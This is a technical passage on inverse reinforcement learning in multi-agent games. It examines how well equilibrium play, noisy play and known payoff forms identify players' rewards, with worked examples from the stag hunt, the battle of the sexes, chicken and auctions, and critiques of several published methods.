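for every true equilibrium π, every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy π_i′, where V is the value under the candidate reward.

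No reward satisfies the strict inequality, because the alternative π_i′ can be the equilibrium policy itself, which makes the two sides equal. Excluding that case would not be enough, because a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between several actions. Freihaut and Ramponi's February 2025 preprint has the strict sign in the definition for a single equilibrium as well. The NeurIPS version corrects it there but not in Definition 3.5, which also needs ≥.

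With that correction, the definition works very well in the battle of the sexes. Let d be what player 1 would lose, under the recovered reward, by going to the film when player 2 is at the concert. Let e be what player 1 would lose by going to the concert when player 2 is at the film. The three equilibria give three conditions:

- concert together: d ≥ 0
- film together: e ≥ 0
- the mixed equilibrium: (11/23) d = (12/23) e

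So d = 12k and e = 11k for some k ≥ 0, and the true reward has k = 1. Player 2's losses are fixed up to a multiple in the same way. If both multiples are positive, each player's best choice against any behaviour of the other is the same as in the true game. The recovered game then has the same equilibria as the true game, each with a gap of 0.

The proof's reward fails the test because it has d = 0 and e = −19. The own-action reward also fails because it does not allow the film equilibrium. Constant rewards, with k = 0, are still feasible.

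Most of this precision comes from the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the observer has seen only the two pure equilibria, and recovers a reward that gives the players 9 and 1 for the concert together, 1 and 9 for the film together, and 0 for everything else, including all later rounds. Both pure equilibria are strict under this reward. But in its mixed equilibrium, player 1 goes to the concert 90% of the time and player 2 only 10%, so they miss each other 82% of the time. In the true game, each would get 2.1 on average by playing this way and could get 9.9 by always going where the other usually goes, a gap of 7.8.

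Unfortunately, the mixed equilibrium is also the one an observer is least likely to see. Both players do worse in it than in either pure equilibrium. It is also fragile, because if player 2 chooses the concert even slightly more often than the equilibrium requires, player 1 should go there every time. A couple who have settled on the concert would also have no reason to show the observer the film equilibrium.

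The observer can't compute the missing equilibria either, since they depend on the true reward, which the observer is trying to find. Even for a known reward, there may be too many to list. If the players chose among ten events and were rewarded only if they met, there would be 1,023 equilibria, ten of them pure. Fu and colleagues note that without such a list for a candidate reward, it is hard to tell whether the candidate is a correct solution. Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge that seeing several equilibria may be unrealistic and that their definition doesn't make the problem tractable. They turn to noisy experts, who play every action with positive probability.

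Definition 3.5 requires every equilibrium of the true game to be an equilibrium of the recovered game, but not the reverse, so the recovered game can still have new equilibria. Observing more equilibrium play would not remove this limit. If the true game has only one equilibrium, Definition 3.5 adds nothing to the original definition.

The hunters' dominance game is such a case, so the stag hunt payoffs satisfy Definition 3.5 for it even though they have an extra equilibrium at hare. Hunters who learned from those payoffs and settled on hare would each get −1 in the true game, although either could get 0 by switching to stag.

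Observing a player with different partners may be more practical than waiting for other equilibria. If player 1 joins a new partner who always goes to the film, the observer learns that e ≥ 0, the same condition on player 1's reward that the film equilibrium would give. The new partner can have any motives, and the two need not be in equilibrium, as long as player 1 knows what the partner will do and responds as well as possible.

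## Choosing one reward from the feasible set

An observer has often seen only one equilibrium and cannot pair the agents with new partners, but a learner still needs a single reward function to train on. The equilibrium conditions don't determine a unique one, so every algorithm that returns one adds a selection criterion. This criterion determines the payoffs that the observed play leaves unconstrained, and the battle of the sexes example showed how harmful a bad choice can be.

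### Maximum-margin selection

For a single agent, Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, minus a penalty for large rewards. The rule carries over to games, one player at a time. Suppose both hunters hunt stag and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For hunter 1, the observer then maximises

R_1(stag, stag) − R_1(hare, stag) − c · (sum of the absolute values of all four payoffs),

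subject to R_1(stag, stag) ≥ R_1(hare, stag). This is a linear programme, since each absolute value splits into linear pieces. Penalising squares makes it a quadratic programme, and another option is to penalise only the largest absolute value. With c = 0.8, the three penalties give these payoffs for hunter 1.

| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True game | Absolute values | Squares | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
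| stag, stag | 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| hare, stag | 0 | −1 | −0.625 | −1 |
| stag, hare | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| hare, hare | 1 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |

The penalty sets those payoffs to zero because hunter 1's margin does not involve them. With these zeros, hunter 1 doesn't care what he hunts when hunter 2 hunts hare, although in the true game he should hunt hare too.

The rule fails when players mix over all their actions. In matching pennies, every feasible reward makes heads and tails equally good, so the margin is always zero and the penalty pushes every payoff to zero. This may partly explain why the rule did badly in a soccer game that Lin and colleagues simulated in 2018, since good play in that game often requires mixing. Players trained on maximum-margin rewards played against players trained on rewards from Lin and colleagues' own method, and never won a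 round in 18 settings of 5,000 rounds each.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the rule to four traffic signals under a central controller. Each signal chooses among four configurations of green lights, and its state records whether the traffic waiting for each is low, medium or high. Each signal has 81 states, but all four together have about 43 million, so they solved a separate programme for each signal. The experts were hand-written priority rules, and the data were about 15,000 decisions per signal. During the simulation, the number of waiting cars rose sharply under the experts but stayed nearly constant under the learned controller.

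The recovered rewards probably do not explain the improvement, since the programme's constraints make the experts' own actions optimal under those rewards. The learned controller also picked actions at random, favouring those with higher values, so every direction got a turn. The experts kept serving their priority direction while cars queued elsewhere.

A later section covers the test that Freihaut and Ramponi ran on maximum-margin rewards in a grid world.

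### A prior over rewards

Instead of a margin, the observer can state in advance which rewards seem plausible. For zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2014 to describe this belief by a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and to return the most plausible reward that satisfies the equilibrium conditions. That means minimising

½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

over the feasible set, which is a quadratic programme.

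In zero-sum matching pennies, the conditions are a = d and b = c. If the observer guesses a = 1 and b = c = d = 0, with equal and independent uncertainty about each payoff, the programme moves the guess as little as possible and returns a = d = 0.5 and b = c = 0. If the observer wrongly guesses that player 1 wants to mismatch, with payoffs −1, 1, 1 and −1, the guess is already feasible, so the programme returns it unchanged however much data the observer has.

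Lin and colleagues tested how much the prior matters in a soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. Players can carry the ball or shoot, and the chance of scoring depends on where they shoot from. The observer knows both players' policies exactly and tries to infer the chance of scoring from each position. A learner then uses the recovered rewards to play against an opponent who knows the true rewards, in a version of the game with a different probability of losing the ball in a collision.

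The experiment combined three prior means with two covariances. Under the weak covariance, all rewards are independent. The strong one encodes the assumption that the reward for a shot depends only on the shooter's position and that all other actions in a state earn the same reward. In the table, the error is the root-mean-square error in the scoring chances, and the wins are the learner's share of decided rounds.

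| Prior mean rewards | Error, weak | Error, strong | Wins, weak | Wins, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ball | 0.454 | 0.067 | 0% | 49.6% |
| Having it near the goal line, and shooting | 0.217 | 0.039 | 37.6% | 49.7% |
| Having it at the goal, and shooting | 0.206 | 0.026 | 37.6% | 49.2% |

With the weakest prior, the learner did worse than one that moved at random, which won 23%. Its mean assigns a reward to possession everywhere, which presumably gives the learner little reason to score. But the same crude mean worked almost perfectly with the strong covariance, which encodes which rewards must be equal, so knowing those equalities helped more than a good guess at the rewards' values.

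Games that are not zero-sum may have several equilibria. One of the methods that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2018 assumes that the players choose the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value. It looks for rewards that give the observed play a high total value and leave little to gain from cooperating for one step, and it can add a penalty on non-zero rewards. In tests on two small grid games, where two agents walk home and must avoid collisions, the method recovered the rewards with zero error, while maximum-margin selection had an error of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

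These games suited the method because the agents did play the equilibrium with the highest total reward, and their true rewards were 1 for reaching home and 0 otherwise. In the stag hunt, with the penalty applied and payoffs limited to between −1 and 1, the method gives both hunters 1 for the observed outcome and 0 for everything else. If the hunters had settled on hare, the inferred rewards would make hare their best joint outcome, although their true total is 2 from hare and 6 from stag.

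### Noisy responses and adversarial training

In the model used by Yu and colleagues, players take turns revising their actions. Given the others' current actions, each player picks an action with probability proportional to exp(reward / λ), where λ is the temperature. Repeating this leads to a single long-run distribution over joint actions, so Yu and colleagues don't have to say which equilibrium the players chose.

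In the stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 0, 0 and 1 and λ = 1, both hunters hunt stag 81% of the time, both hunt hare 11% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 4% of the time. The hunters' actions are correlated. Each hunts stag 85% of the time, so if they chose independently, both would hunt stag only 72% of the time.

The observer then looks for rewards that make each player's action likely given what the others did. In this example, (stag, stag) occurs 81% of the time and (hare, stag) 4%, which implies that R_1(stag, stag) exceeds R_1(hare, stag) by log(81/4), or about 3. Similarly, (hare, hare) occurs 11% of the time and (stag, hare) 4%, which implies that R_1(hare, hare) exceeds R_1(stag, hare) by about 1. Both differences match the true game. But if the hunters always hunt stag, the data don't constrain the second difference, so its estimate depends on how the reward model generalises.

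For large games, Yu and colleagues use adversarial training, which in its single-agent form pits a learner against a classifier. The classifier tries to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner tries to fool it. The classifier computes

exp(f) / (exp(f) + q),

where q is the learner's probability of the action and f is a score made up of a reward estimate and a separate shaping term. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than ½, so f equals log q. Without the split into reward and shaping, f would only restate the policy.

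In simulated tasks with cooperation and competition, Yu and colleagues recovered rewards that correlated highly with the true ones, and their learners imitated the experts better than learners trained with earlier methods. The correlation can be high even when the recovered rewards are wrong in situations that the experts rarely reach.

### One single-agent problem per player

Fu and colleagues recover each player's reward separately. They fix the other players at their observed policies, which leaves a single-agent decision problem, and apply an ordinary single-agent method to it. This avoids solving the game, which many other methods do each time they adjust the candidate reward.

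The method's guarantees, mentioned in the battle of the sexes example, rely on a property that Fu and colleagues call utility matching. It requires a policy trained on the recovered reward to earn within ε of what the expert earns under every reward function in a broad class.

The proof that the learned policies are close to an equilibrium of the true game shows why this guarantee covers only one-shot games. The proof replaces the observed policies with the learned ones, one player at a time. In a one-shot game, when the other players' policies are fixed, each action of the player being replaced gives one expected value for any player's payoff. These values form a reward function in the class, so each replacement changes any player's return by at most ε. In a Markov game, the other players' policies also affect the transitions that follow a player's actions, and the single-agent guarantee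 does not cover the new transitions.

Utility matching requires the learner to nearly copy the expert. If the class contains all rewards between −1 and 1, two policies in a one-shot game satisfy the condition only if their probabilities differ by at most ε in total. In matching pennies, any reward that explains an even mix also makes "always heads" optimal, but under a reward of 1 for heads and −1 for tails, that policy earns 1 more than the expert. With ε = 1 and two players, the guarantee of 2Nε limits the gain from deviating to 4, which is uninformative because the gain can't exceed 2 under these rewards. For mixed equilibria, the guarantee is useful only if the learner has a reason to randomise, such as a bonus for doing so.

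In Markov games, the method also has to estimate the other players' policies. If each estimate is off by at most δ in any state and rewards are at most r_max, this adds up to

2 r_max N δ / (1 − γ)²

to the error. For two players, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of only 1%, that is 4, when no return can exceed 10.

Fu and colleagues found that the method did better than these bounds suggest. In Keep-Away, one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. After training, the most that either player could gain by deviating was 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the experts, 0.032 for plain copying and 41 for random play. Fu and colleagues consider their method and plain copying roughly equivalent. But the first agent's return was −6.5 with their method and −3.9 with copying, so a small gain from deviating does not mean the learners reproduced the experts' results.

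An experiment with the game of chicken shows what the recovered rewards can lack. Two players drive toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The observer sees player 1 swerve and player 2 go straight.

| Player 1, player 2 | True payoffs | Recovered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| swerve, swerve | 0, 0 | 0.255, −0.233 |
| swerve, straight (observed) | −1, 1 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| straight, swerve | 1, −1 | −0.245, −0.233 |
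| straight, straight | −10, −10 | −0.245, 0.267 |

(The paper prints the 1 and the −1 the other way round, but then the observed play would not be an equilibrium.)

Learners trained on the recovered payoffs repeat the observed play exactly, so no one could gain by deviating. But the recovered payoffs no longer reflect the danger of a crash. Each player gets 0.5 more for its own observed action than for the other one, whatever the opponent does. Apart from scale and a constant, this is the own-action reward from the battle of the sexes. If player 2 later meets a driver who always goes straight, maximizing the recovered reward means going straight as well. Player 2 then gets −10, when it would have lost only 1 by swerving.

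The observed play does not constrain the crash payoffs, so letting each player's reward depend on both players' actions would not have been enough to recover the danger of crashing.

### Rewards with a known form

Auctions are easier, because the rules determine how one bidder's payoff depends on the other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner's payoff is the item's value to them, v, minus their bid, so v is the only unknown. Suppose a bidder faces a rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A bid of b wins with probability b and earns b(v − b) on average, which is highest at b = v/2. An observer who sees a bid of 0.3 can infer that v is 0.6, and then knows the bidder's payoff for every combination of bids.

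Fu and colleagues used this in simulated auctions with four bidders. They recovered player 1's reward both as a neural network and as a single number, the player's average valuation. They then weakened the three rivals by lowering their average valuations by 1, and measured player 1's average payoff in a first-price auction.

| Player 1's strategy | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium under the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
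| Copy of the original behaviour | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Equilibrium under the neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Equilibrium under the recovered valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against new rivals, the recovered valuation achieved 99% of the best result. The neural network's flexible reward achieved 79%, no better than copying the observed behavior. It explained the original auction well enough but did not capture the rules that carry over to a new one.

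The same approach works whenever the observer knows the payoffs up to a few parameters θ. A min-max version looks for the θ under which the players' best deviations gain the least:

minimise over θ the maximum, over deviations, of Σ_i [R_i(i deviates alone; θ) − R_i(observed play; θ)].

The minimum is zero if some θ makes the observed play an equilibrium. One procedure adjusts θ while another searches for profitable deviations. Suppose a shared stag is worth θ to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and hunting stag alone gives 0. If both hunters always hunt stag, every θ of at least 1 achieves the minimum, and the method may return any of them. If each hunter independently hunts stag with probability 1/2, only θ = 2 achieves it. So when the reward has a restricted form, mixed play can determine θ exactly, though pure play may still give only a bound.

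When a range of parameters remains, Cui, Yu and colleagues choose its incenter, roughly the point farthest from the nearest constraint, in *Inverse Game Theory* (2025). If the observed play is consistent with any θ from 1 to 3, that point is 2. A small error in the observed equilibrium may shift the limits slightly, but 2 will still lie between them. This makes the incenter a cautious choice, although nothing about the players makes the true θ more likely to lie in the middle. Cui and colleagues tested the method on price competition and traffic networks, where it outperformed existing methods.

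Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that players care about each other. An agent's reward is

R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + w_i · (average of r_k(s, a_k) over the other agents k in the group),

where r_i is what the agent wants for itself and w_i is its altruism. A selfish agent has w_i = 0, one that cares about the others as much as itself has w_i = 1, and a spiteful one has a negative w_i.

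A chef who hands ingredients to a colleague may want the colleague to do well, or may simply like handing things over. If the chef stops doing it for colleagues who have no use for the ingredients, the second explanation fails. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this for noisy players. With only one group, the observer can recover the intrinsic rewards at best up to shaping, even if the altruism levels are known. If every agent appears in two groups that lead to sufficiently different transitions, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant, and not knowing the altruism levels adds no ambiguity. One additional agent can be enough, because in a two-player game three agents form three pairs, and each agent belongs to two of them.

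In tests on random Markov games and on the cooking game Overcooked with antisocial chefs, the approach accurately separated intrinsic rewards from altruism. Methods that don't separate them can produce hostile behaviour when the designer asks for cooperation. For example, if a chef has w = −1, a helper that maximises this chef's total reward will also work against the other chef, because the total includes the first chef's spite.

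The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards all the others, so a chef who helps only friends would mislead the observer. Because r_i depends only on agent i's own action, altruism can't affect choices in a one-shot game, where an agent has no influence on what the others receive. To represent the stag hunt, the designer would have to make the catch part of a later state.

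### How hard the computation is

If the observer knows the equilibrium and the transition rule, the feasible set is a polyhedron, a region bounded by linear inequalities, and a linear programme can find a point in it. But the programme can be very large. With 20 drivers who each choose between two roads, each driver has 2²⁰, or about a million, payoffs, one for each combination of choices.

Most games that people study have a shorter description. If a driver's delay depends only on the road and the number of cars on it, 40 numbers are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, consider games in which a player's payoff is a sum of parameters v_i(o), one for each outcome o that occurs, such as "road A with seven cars". For every action a that player i sometimes plays and every alternative a′, equilibrium then requires

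Σ_o v_i(o) · [P(o | a) − P(o | a′)] ≥ 0,

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o when player i plays a and the others follow their observed policies.

The programme now has 40 unknowns per driver, but the observer still needs a way to compute the probabilities without listing a million joint actions. For traffic, the observer can add one driver at a time and update the distribution of the number of cars. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that an observer can find consistent payoffs in polynomial time for such congestion games, graphical games (where payoffs depend only on a player's neighbours in a network), and several other families.

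A fast algorithm can still return an uninformative reward. To exclude the zero reward, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to add up to 1, but in graphical games this still allows constant payoffs. As a remedy, they suggest requiring nonnegative parameters and choosing those with maximum entropy. This instead favors constant payoffs, because entropy is highest when all the parameters are equal. In the stag hunt, it would return 0.25 for all four payoffs.

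The problem becomes NP-hard if the observer must also work out the structure of the game, for example which players affect each other. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of three-term clauses. Every clause becomes a game, and every variable becomes a player with the actions "true" and "false". In each game, one of the clause's three players has a link to an extra player, but the observer doesn't know which. Choosing the link amounts to choosing which term makes the clause true. A player's payoffs must be the same in all games, so no variable can count as true in one clause and false in another. Finding payoffs and links that fit all the games would therefore solve the 3-SAT problem. If the observer knows the links, finding the payoffs in these games is easy.

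## Noisy play: rewards that explain a quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995).

An observer can learn more about a player's rewards when the player makes mistakes. If a hunter always hunts stag, the observer learns only that hare is no better for him. If he hunts hare 6% of the time, the observer can also work out how much worse hare is, if the observer knows how noisy he is. Freihaut and Ramponi turn to noisy experts for this reason, and because they expect noise to leave the game with a single equilibrium. However, noise adds information only about averages over the other player's actions, and the equilibrium is unique only in some games or when the noise is high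 enough.

### The logit rule

Write μ(a | s) for player 1's policy and ν(b | s) for player 2's. If player 1 plays a in state s, its average action value is

q(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) Q(s, a, b).

A player without noise would always pick the action with the highest q. The usual way to model noise is to give the player a bonus for randomising, equal to the temperature λ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy is −Σ_a μ(a | s) log μ(a | s), which is zero for a pure policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. In each state, player 1 then maximises

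Σ_a μ(a | s) q(s, a) − λ Σ_a μ(a | s) log μ(a | s).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so q(s, a) − λ log μ(a | s) must be the same number for every action. Call that number V(s). It is the player's value in state s, including the bonus. Solving for μ gives the logit rule:

μ(a | s) = exp(q(s, a) / λ) / Σ_a′ exp(q(s, a′) / λ).

Every action has positive probability. As λ falls to zero, the player almost always picks a best action, and as λ grows, it approaches choosing all actions with equal probability. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows this rule against the other's actual policy.

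### Solving for the reward

Since q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log μ(a | s), the definition of Q gives

Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P̄ is the transition rule of player 1's induced decision problem, averaged over player 2's play. Conversely, if a reward satisfies this equation for some V, the observed μ is the logit response to ν. Substituting the equation back into the logit rule confirms that V is the player's value, and with γ below 1 no other value function fits.

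We can write the whole feasible set in the same form as for Nash equilibria:

R(s, a, b) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) + B(s, a, b), with Σ_b ν(b | s) B(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s).

In a quantal response equilibrium, the average of B is a known number for every action, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it had to be zero for the actions the player used and at most zero for the rest. Freihaut and Ramponi's Lemma 3.6 describes the same set differently. The observer picks V and, for each state and own action, all but one of the rewards. The equation then gives the last one.

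Noise therefore turns the inequalities of pure play into equations. With one state and ten actions per player, pure play puts nine inequalities on player 1's 100 rewards. Noisy play gives ten equations, and eliminating V leaves nine. The feasible set then has 91 dimensions, as many as for a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 mixes over all ten actions. But a Nash player mixes only between equally good actions, whereas the equations for a noisy player also determine how much worse the other actions are than the best one.

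Constant rewards are also ruled out, unless the player chooses all its actions equally often. The own-action reward remains feasible, because V = 0 and R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) always satisfy the equation. This reward contains no information beyond the policy itself.

All of this depends on the logit rule being right. Suppose a hunter misses the stag trail 6% of the time for reasons unrelated to the stakes. The observer would still read that 6% as a measure of how much he prefers stag. (Econometric models, which the section on airline entry covers, instead attribute randomness to parts of the payoffs that the analyst cannot see.)

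### A noisy stag hunt

Take the stag hunt in which each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, each hunts stag 94% of the time in equilibrium. Let d be what hunter 1 loses by hunting hare when hunter 2 hunts stag, and e what he loses by hunting stag when hunter 2 hunts hare. The equation for hunter 1 becomes

0.94 d − 0.06 e = log(0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 2.76.

Pure play would have given only d ≥ 0. The following pairs all satisfy the new equation, up to rounding.

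| What hunter 1 wants | d | e |
|---|---|---|
| To hunt the same animal (true game) | 3 | 1 |
| Stag, whatever hunter 2 does | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Stag, by the same margin whatever hunter 2 does | 2.76 | −2.76 |
| To hunt a different animal | −1 | −62 |

If the observer knows that payoffs lie between −3 and 3, no difference can exceed 6, so d must lie between about 2.56 and 3.32. That rules out the last row. But e can still be anything from −6 to 6, because hunter 2 hunts hare so rarely that e has little effect on hunter 1's behaviour. The observer therefore can't tell a coordination game from one in which stag is always better.

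Less noise makes this worse. With λ = 0.25, the hunters can settle into an equilibrium where each hunts hare about six times in a million. The observer would need an enormous number of hunts to estimate that frequency, and e would have almost no effect on it.

### Is the equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi present uniqueness as a general property of entropy-regularised games, but the same stag hunt is a counterexample. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability x, stag gives 3x and hare gives 1 − x, a difference of 4x − 1. A symmetric equilibrium therefore requires

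x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x − 1) / λ)).

At λ = 0.25, this has three solutions, near 0.03, 0.13 and 1.00. There are no asymmetric equilibria. If hunter 1 hunted stag more often than hunter 2, hunter 2 would face the partner more likely to hunt stag, and so by the logit rule would hunt stag more often than hunter 1, a contradiction.

The three equilibria correspond to the three Nash equilibria of the game without noise. All three exist for λ up to about 0.279, and above that only the one where both players usually hunt stag remains.

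McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one quantal response equilibrium under the logit rule, that it is unique if the noise is high enough, and that any limit of such equilibria as the noise vanishes is a Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt illustrates why high noise guarantees uniqueness in two-by-two games. If the other hunter's probability of hunting stag rises by a small amount δ, hunter 1's expected reward for stag rises by 4δ relative to hare, and the logit rule raises hunter 1's own probability by at most δ/λ, which is less than δ when λ is above 1. The same holds with the hunters swapped, so if there were two equilibria, each hunter's probability would have to differ between them by less than the other's, which is impossible. The condition that λ is above 1 is stricter than necessary here, since λ = 0.279 is already enough for uniqueness.

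Freihaut and Ramponi cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove's *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), which concerns a narrower class, weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. In these games, every pair of players plays a two-player game, and the players' payoffs, suitably weighted, always add up to zero. Games in this class, which does not include the stag hunt, have a unique equilibrium at any positive noise level.

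The formula for the feasible set does not rely on the equilibrium being unique, so it still holds. But the equilibrium selection problem remains. Suppose an observer recovers the hunters' true rewards from play near x = 1.00, and new hunters with the same λ of 0.25 learn from those rewards. The new hunters may settle near x = 0.03, where each gets 0.95 on average instead of 3.

Yu and colleagues' turn-taking model avoids this problem, but its players' actions are correlated, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they are independent.

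### The test with noisy experts

Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their battle of the sexes simulation with noisy experts. They computed a quantal response equilibrium for state s0 by updating each player's policy against the other's until neither changed. The rewards recovered from Nash play sometimes produced new pure equilibria, while those recovered from noisy play produced none and correlated more closely with the true rewards. The correlation axis is marked only up to 0.6, so even the rewards recovered from noisy play were far from a perfect match.

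The paper gives neither λ nor the rule for picking a reward, and the results depend on both. Considering only the rewards in s0, going to the concert together gives players 1 and 2 rewards of 3 and 2, and going to the film together gives them 2 and 3. At λ = 1, this game still has three quantal response equilibria. In one of them, player 1 goes to the concert 88% of the time and player 2 80%. A reward that explains this play can have a new pure equilibrium only if some of its payoffs differ by more than 10, so there can be none if the observer limits rewards to between −3 and 3.

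At λ = 2, the equilibrium is unique, but the players now mix almost evenly. Player 1 goes to the concert 54% of the time and player 2 46% of the time. Both of these games produce that play.

| Player 1, player 2 | True rewards | Another feasible reward |
|---|---|---|
| concert, concert | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| concert, film | 0, 0 | 1.43, 1 |
| film, concert | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| film, film | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

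Under the alternative reward, the players want to avoid each other. Both mismatches are strict equilibria, and neither of the true game's pure equilibria is still an equilibrium. The alternative reward is also negatively correlated with the true reward. A game recovered from noisy play can therefore have new pure equilibria. In this game, enough noise to make the equilibrium unique also makes it hard to tell whether the players want to meet.

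Correlation is also an imperfect measure of success. Adding 5 to player 1's reward whenever player 2 goes to the concert changes the correlation but not either player's choices in a one-shot game.

### One agent in two environments

With a single agent there is nothing to average over, and the equation becomes

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch derived this in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, so the only ambiguity left is shaping. The losses A, which are unknown in the formula for a perfectly optimal expert, are known here.

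A second environment can remove the shaping too. The agent in the earlier example can move from x to y or stay in x, and can play a or b in y, with γ = 0.5. In the first environment, moving always works, and in the second it fails three times out of four. If two reward functions explain the noisy agent's behaviour in both environments, their difference must be pure shaping in each, with some function U in the first and U′ in the second.

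- Staying in x gives 0.5 · U(x) = 0.5 · U′(x), so the functions agree in x.
- Playing a in y gives 0.5 · U(y) = 0.5 · U′(y), so they also agree in y.
- Moving gives U(x) − 0.5 · U(y) = U(x) − 0.5 · (0.75 · U(x) + 0.25 · U(y)), so U(x) = U(y).

U is therefore constant, so the two reward functions differ only by a constant, and the observer has recovered all four rewards except for their overall level. With an optimal expert, the same two environments only narrowed R(x, stay) to between 0.6 and 1.5, even though the other two rewards in that example were known.

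Rolland and colleagues generalized this argument into a test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where Pₖₐ holds the transition probabilities for a in environment k, and then stacks these blocks for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and the rank is one less than this because the constant remains undetermined. In the example, the rank is 3.

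### A new opponent as a new environment

In a game, the observer may not need a second environment, because a change in the opponent's policy changes a player's induced transition rule. In the two-player version of the example, the players leave x only if both move, so a partner who moves a quarter of the time has the same effect on player 1 as a road that is blocked three quarters of the time.

Freihaut and Ramponi's Theorem 4.1 applies the rank test to this situation. The observer sees player 1 respond to two opponents whose policies induce different transition rules. If the matrix built from those rules has rank 2|S| − 1, the observer can recover player 1's average reward

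R̄(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b)

up to a constant. The theorem also requires that this average is the same for both opponents, which is a strong condition. If the opponent has two actions and uses them with different frequencies in some state, player 1's reward there cannot depend on the opponent's action at all. The new opponent may change where player 1 goes next, but not what it gets now.

The earlier table for this game happens to allow it. In x, player 1 gets 0 for moving and 1 for staying, whatever the partner does. In y, player 1's reward depends on the partner's action, so both partners must play a with the same probability there. If that probability is 1/2, player 1's average rewards in y are (3 + 5)/2 = 4 for a and (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 for b. The observer can recover 0, 1, 4 and 2.5 up to a constant, but not the four separate rewards in y.

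In the stag hunt, the condition fails for any two partners who hunt stag with different frequencies, because a hunter's payoff depends on his partner's choice. But if the observer drops the requirement of equal averages, this dependence means that each new partner in a one-shot game gives a new equation for d and e. If the hunter's λ is known, two such partners are enough to determine both. Suppose λ = 1, and he hunts stag with log-odds 2.6 when his partner does so 90% of the time and −0.6 when his partner does so 10% of the time. Then 0.9d − 0.1e = 2.6 and 0.1d − 0.9e = −0.6, so d = 3 and e = 1.

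### Rewards that split into two parts

Freihaut and Ramponi then look for an assumption under which the observer can recover more than the average. They suppose that player 1's reward is a sum,

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b),

with one part for each player's action. This excludes the stag hunt, because a hunter's gain from choosing stag over hare would have to be the same whatever his partner did.

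Their Proposition 4.3 states that the observer can recover such a reward up to a constant under a rank condition. If the opponent's policy is the same in two environments, the required rank is again 2|S| − 1. But this recovers only R_A plus the average of R_B, up to a constant. The observer still learns how player 1 ranks its own immediate rewards, since the differences in R_A don't depend on the opponent. The observer can't learn how R_B varies across the opponent's individual actions, because raising it for one action and lowering it for another doesn't change player 1's behaviour if the average stays the same.

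The paper gives two different rank conditions for the case of two different opponents. The main text requires rank 2|S|(|B| + 1) − 1, where |B| is the number of the opponent's actions, and Proposition F.5 in the appendix requires |S|(|B| + 1) − 1. The matrix in the appendix has only |S|(|B| + 1) columns, so it cannot reach the rank that the main text requires.

The appendix's condition can't be met either. The unknown values of R_B enter the equations only through one number per state, the difference between their averages under the two opponents. Together with the two value functions, that makes at most 3|S| independent unknowns. The observer can never determine two of these. One is the overall level of the rewards, and the other is how much more player 1 gets per round against one opponent than against the other, since player 1 never chooses between opponents. So the rank is at most 3|S|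 − 2. With two states and two opponent actions, that is 4, but the appendix requires 5 and the main text requires 11.

In a one-shot game, player 1's choice depends only on R_A, because R_B adds the same amount to the payoff of all its actions. Player 1's choices therefore cannot reveal R_B, however many opponents it faces. With several states, R_B can influence player 1's choices, but only by making some states more valuable to reach than others.

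### Zero-sum games

Zero-sum games avoid the uniqueness problem. With entropy bonuses, player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises the same function, which is strictly concave in player 1's policy and strictly convex in player 2's. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium for any λ above zero. Each player's behaviour also gives equations for the same payoff table.

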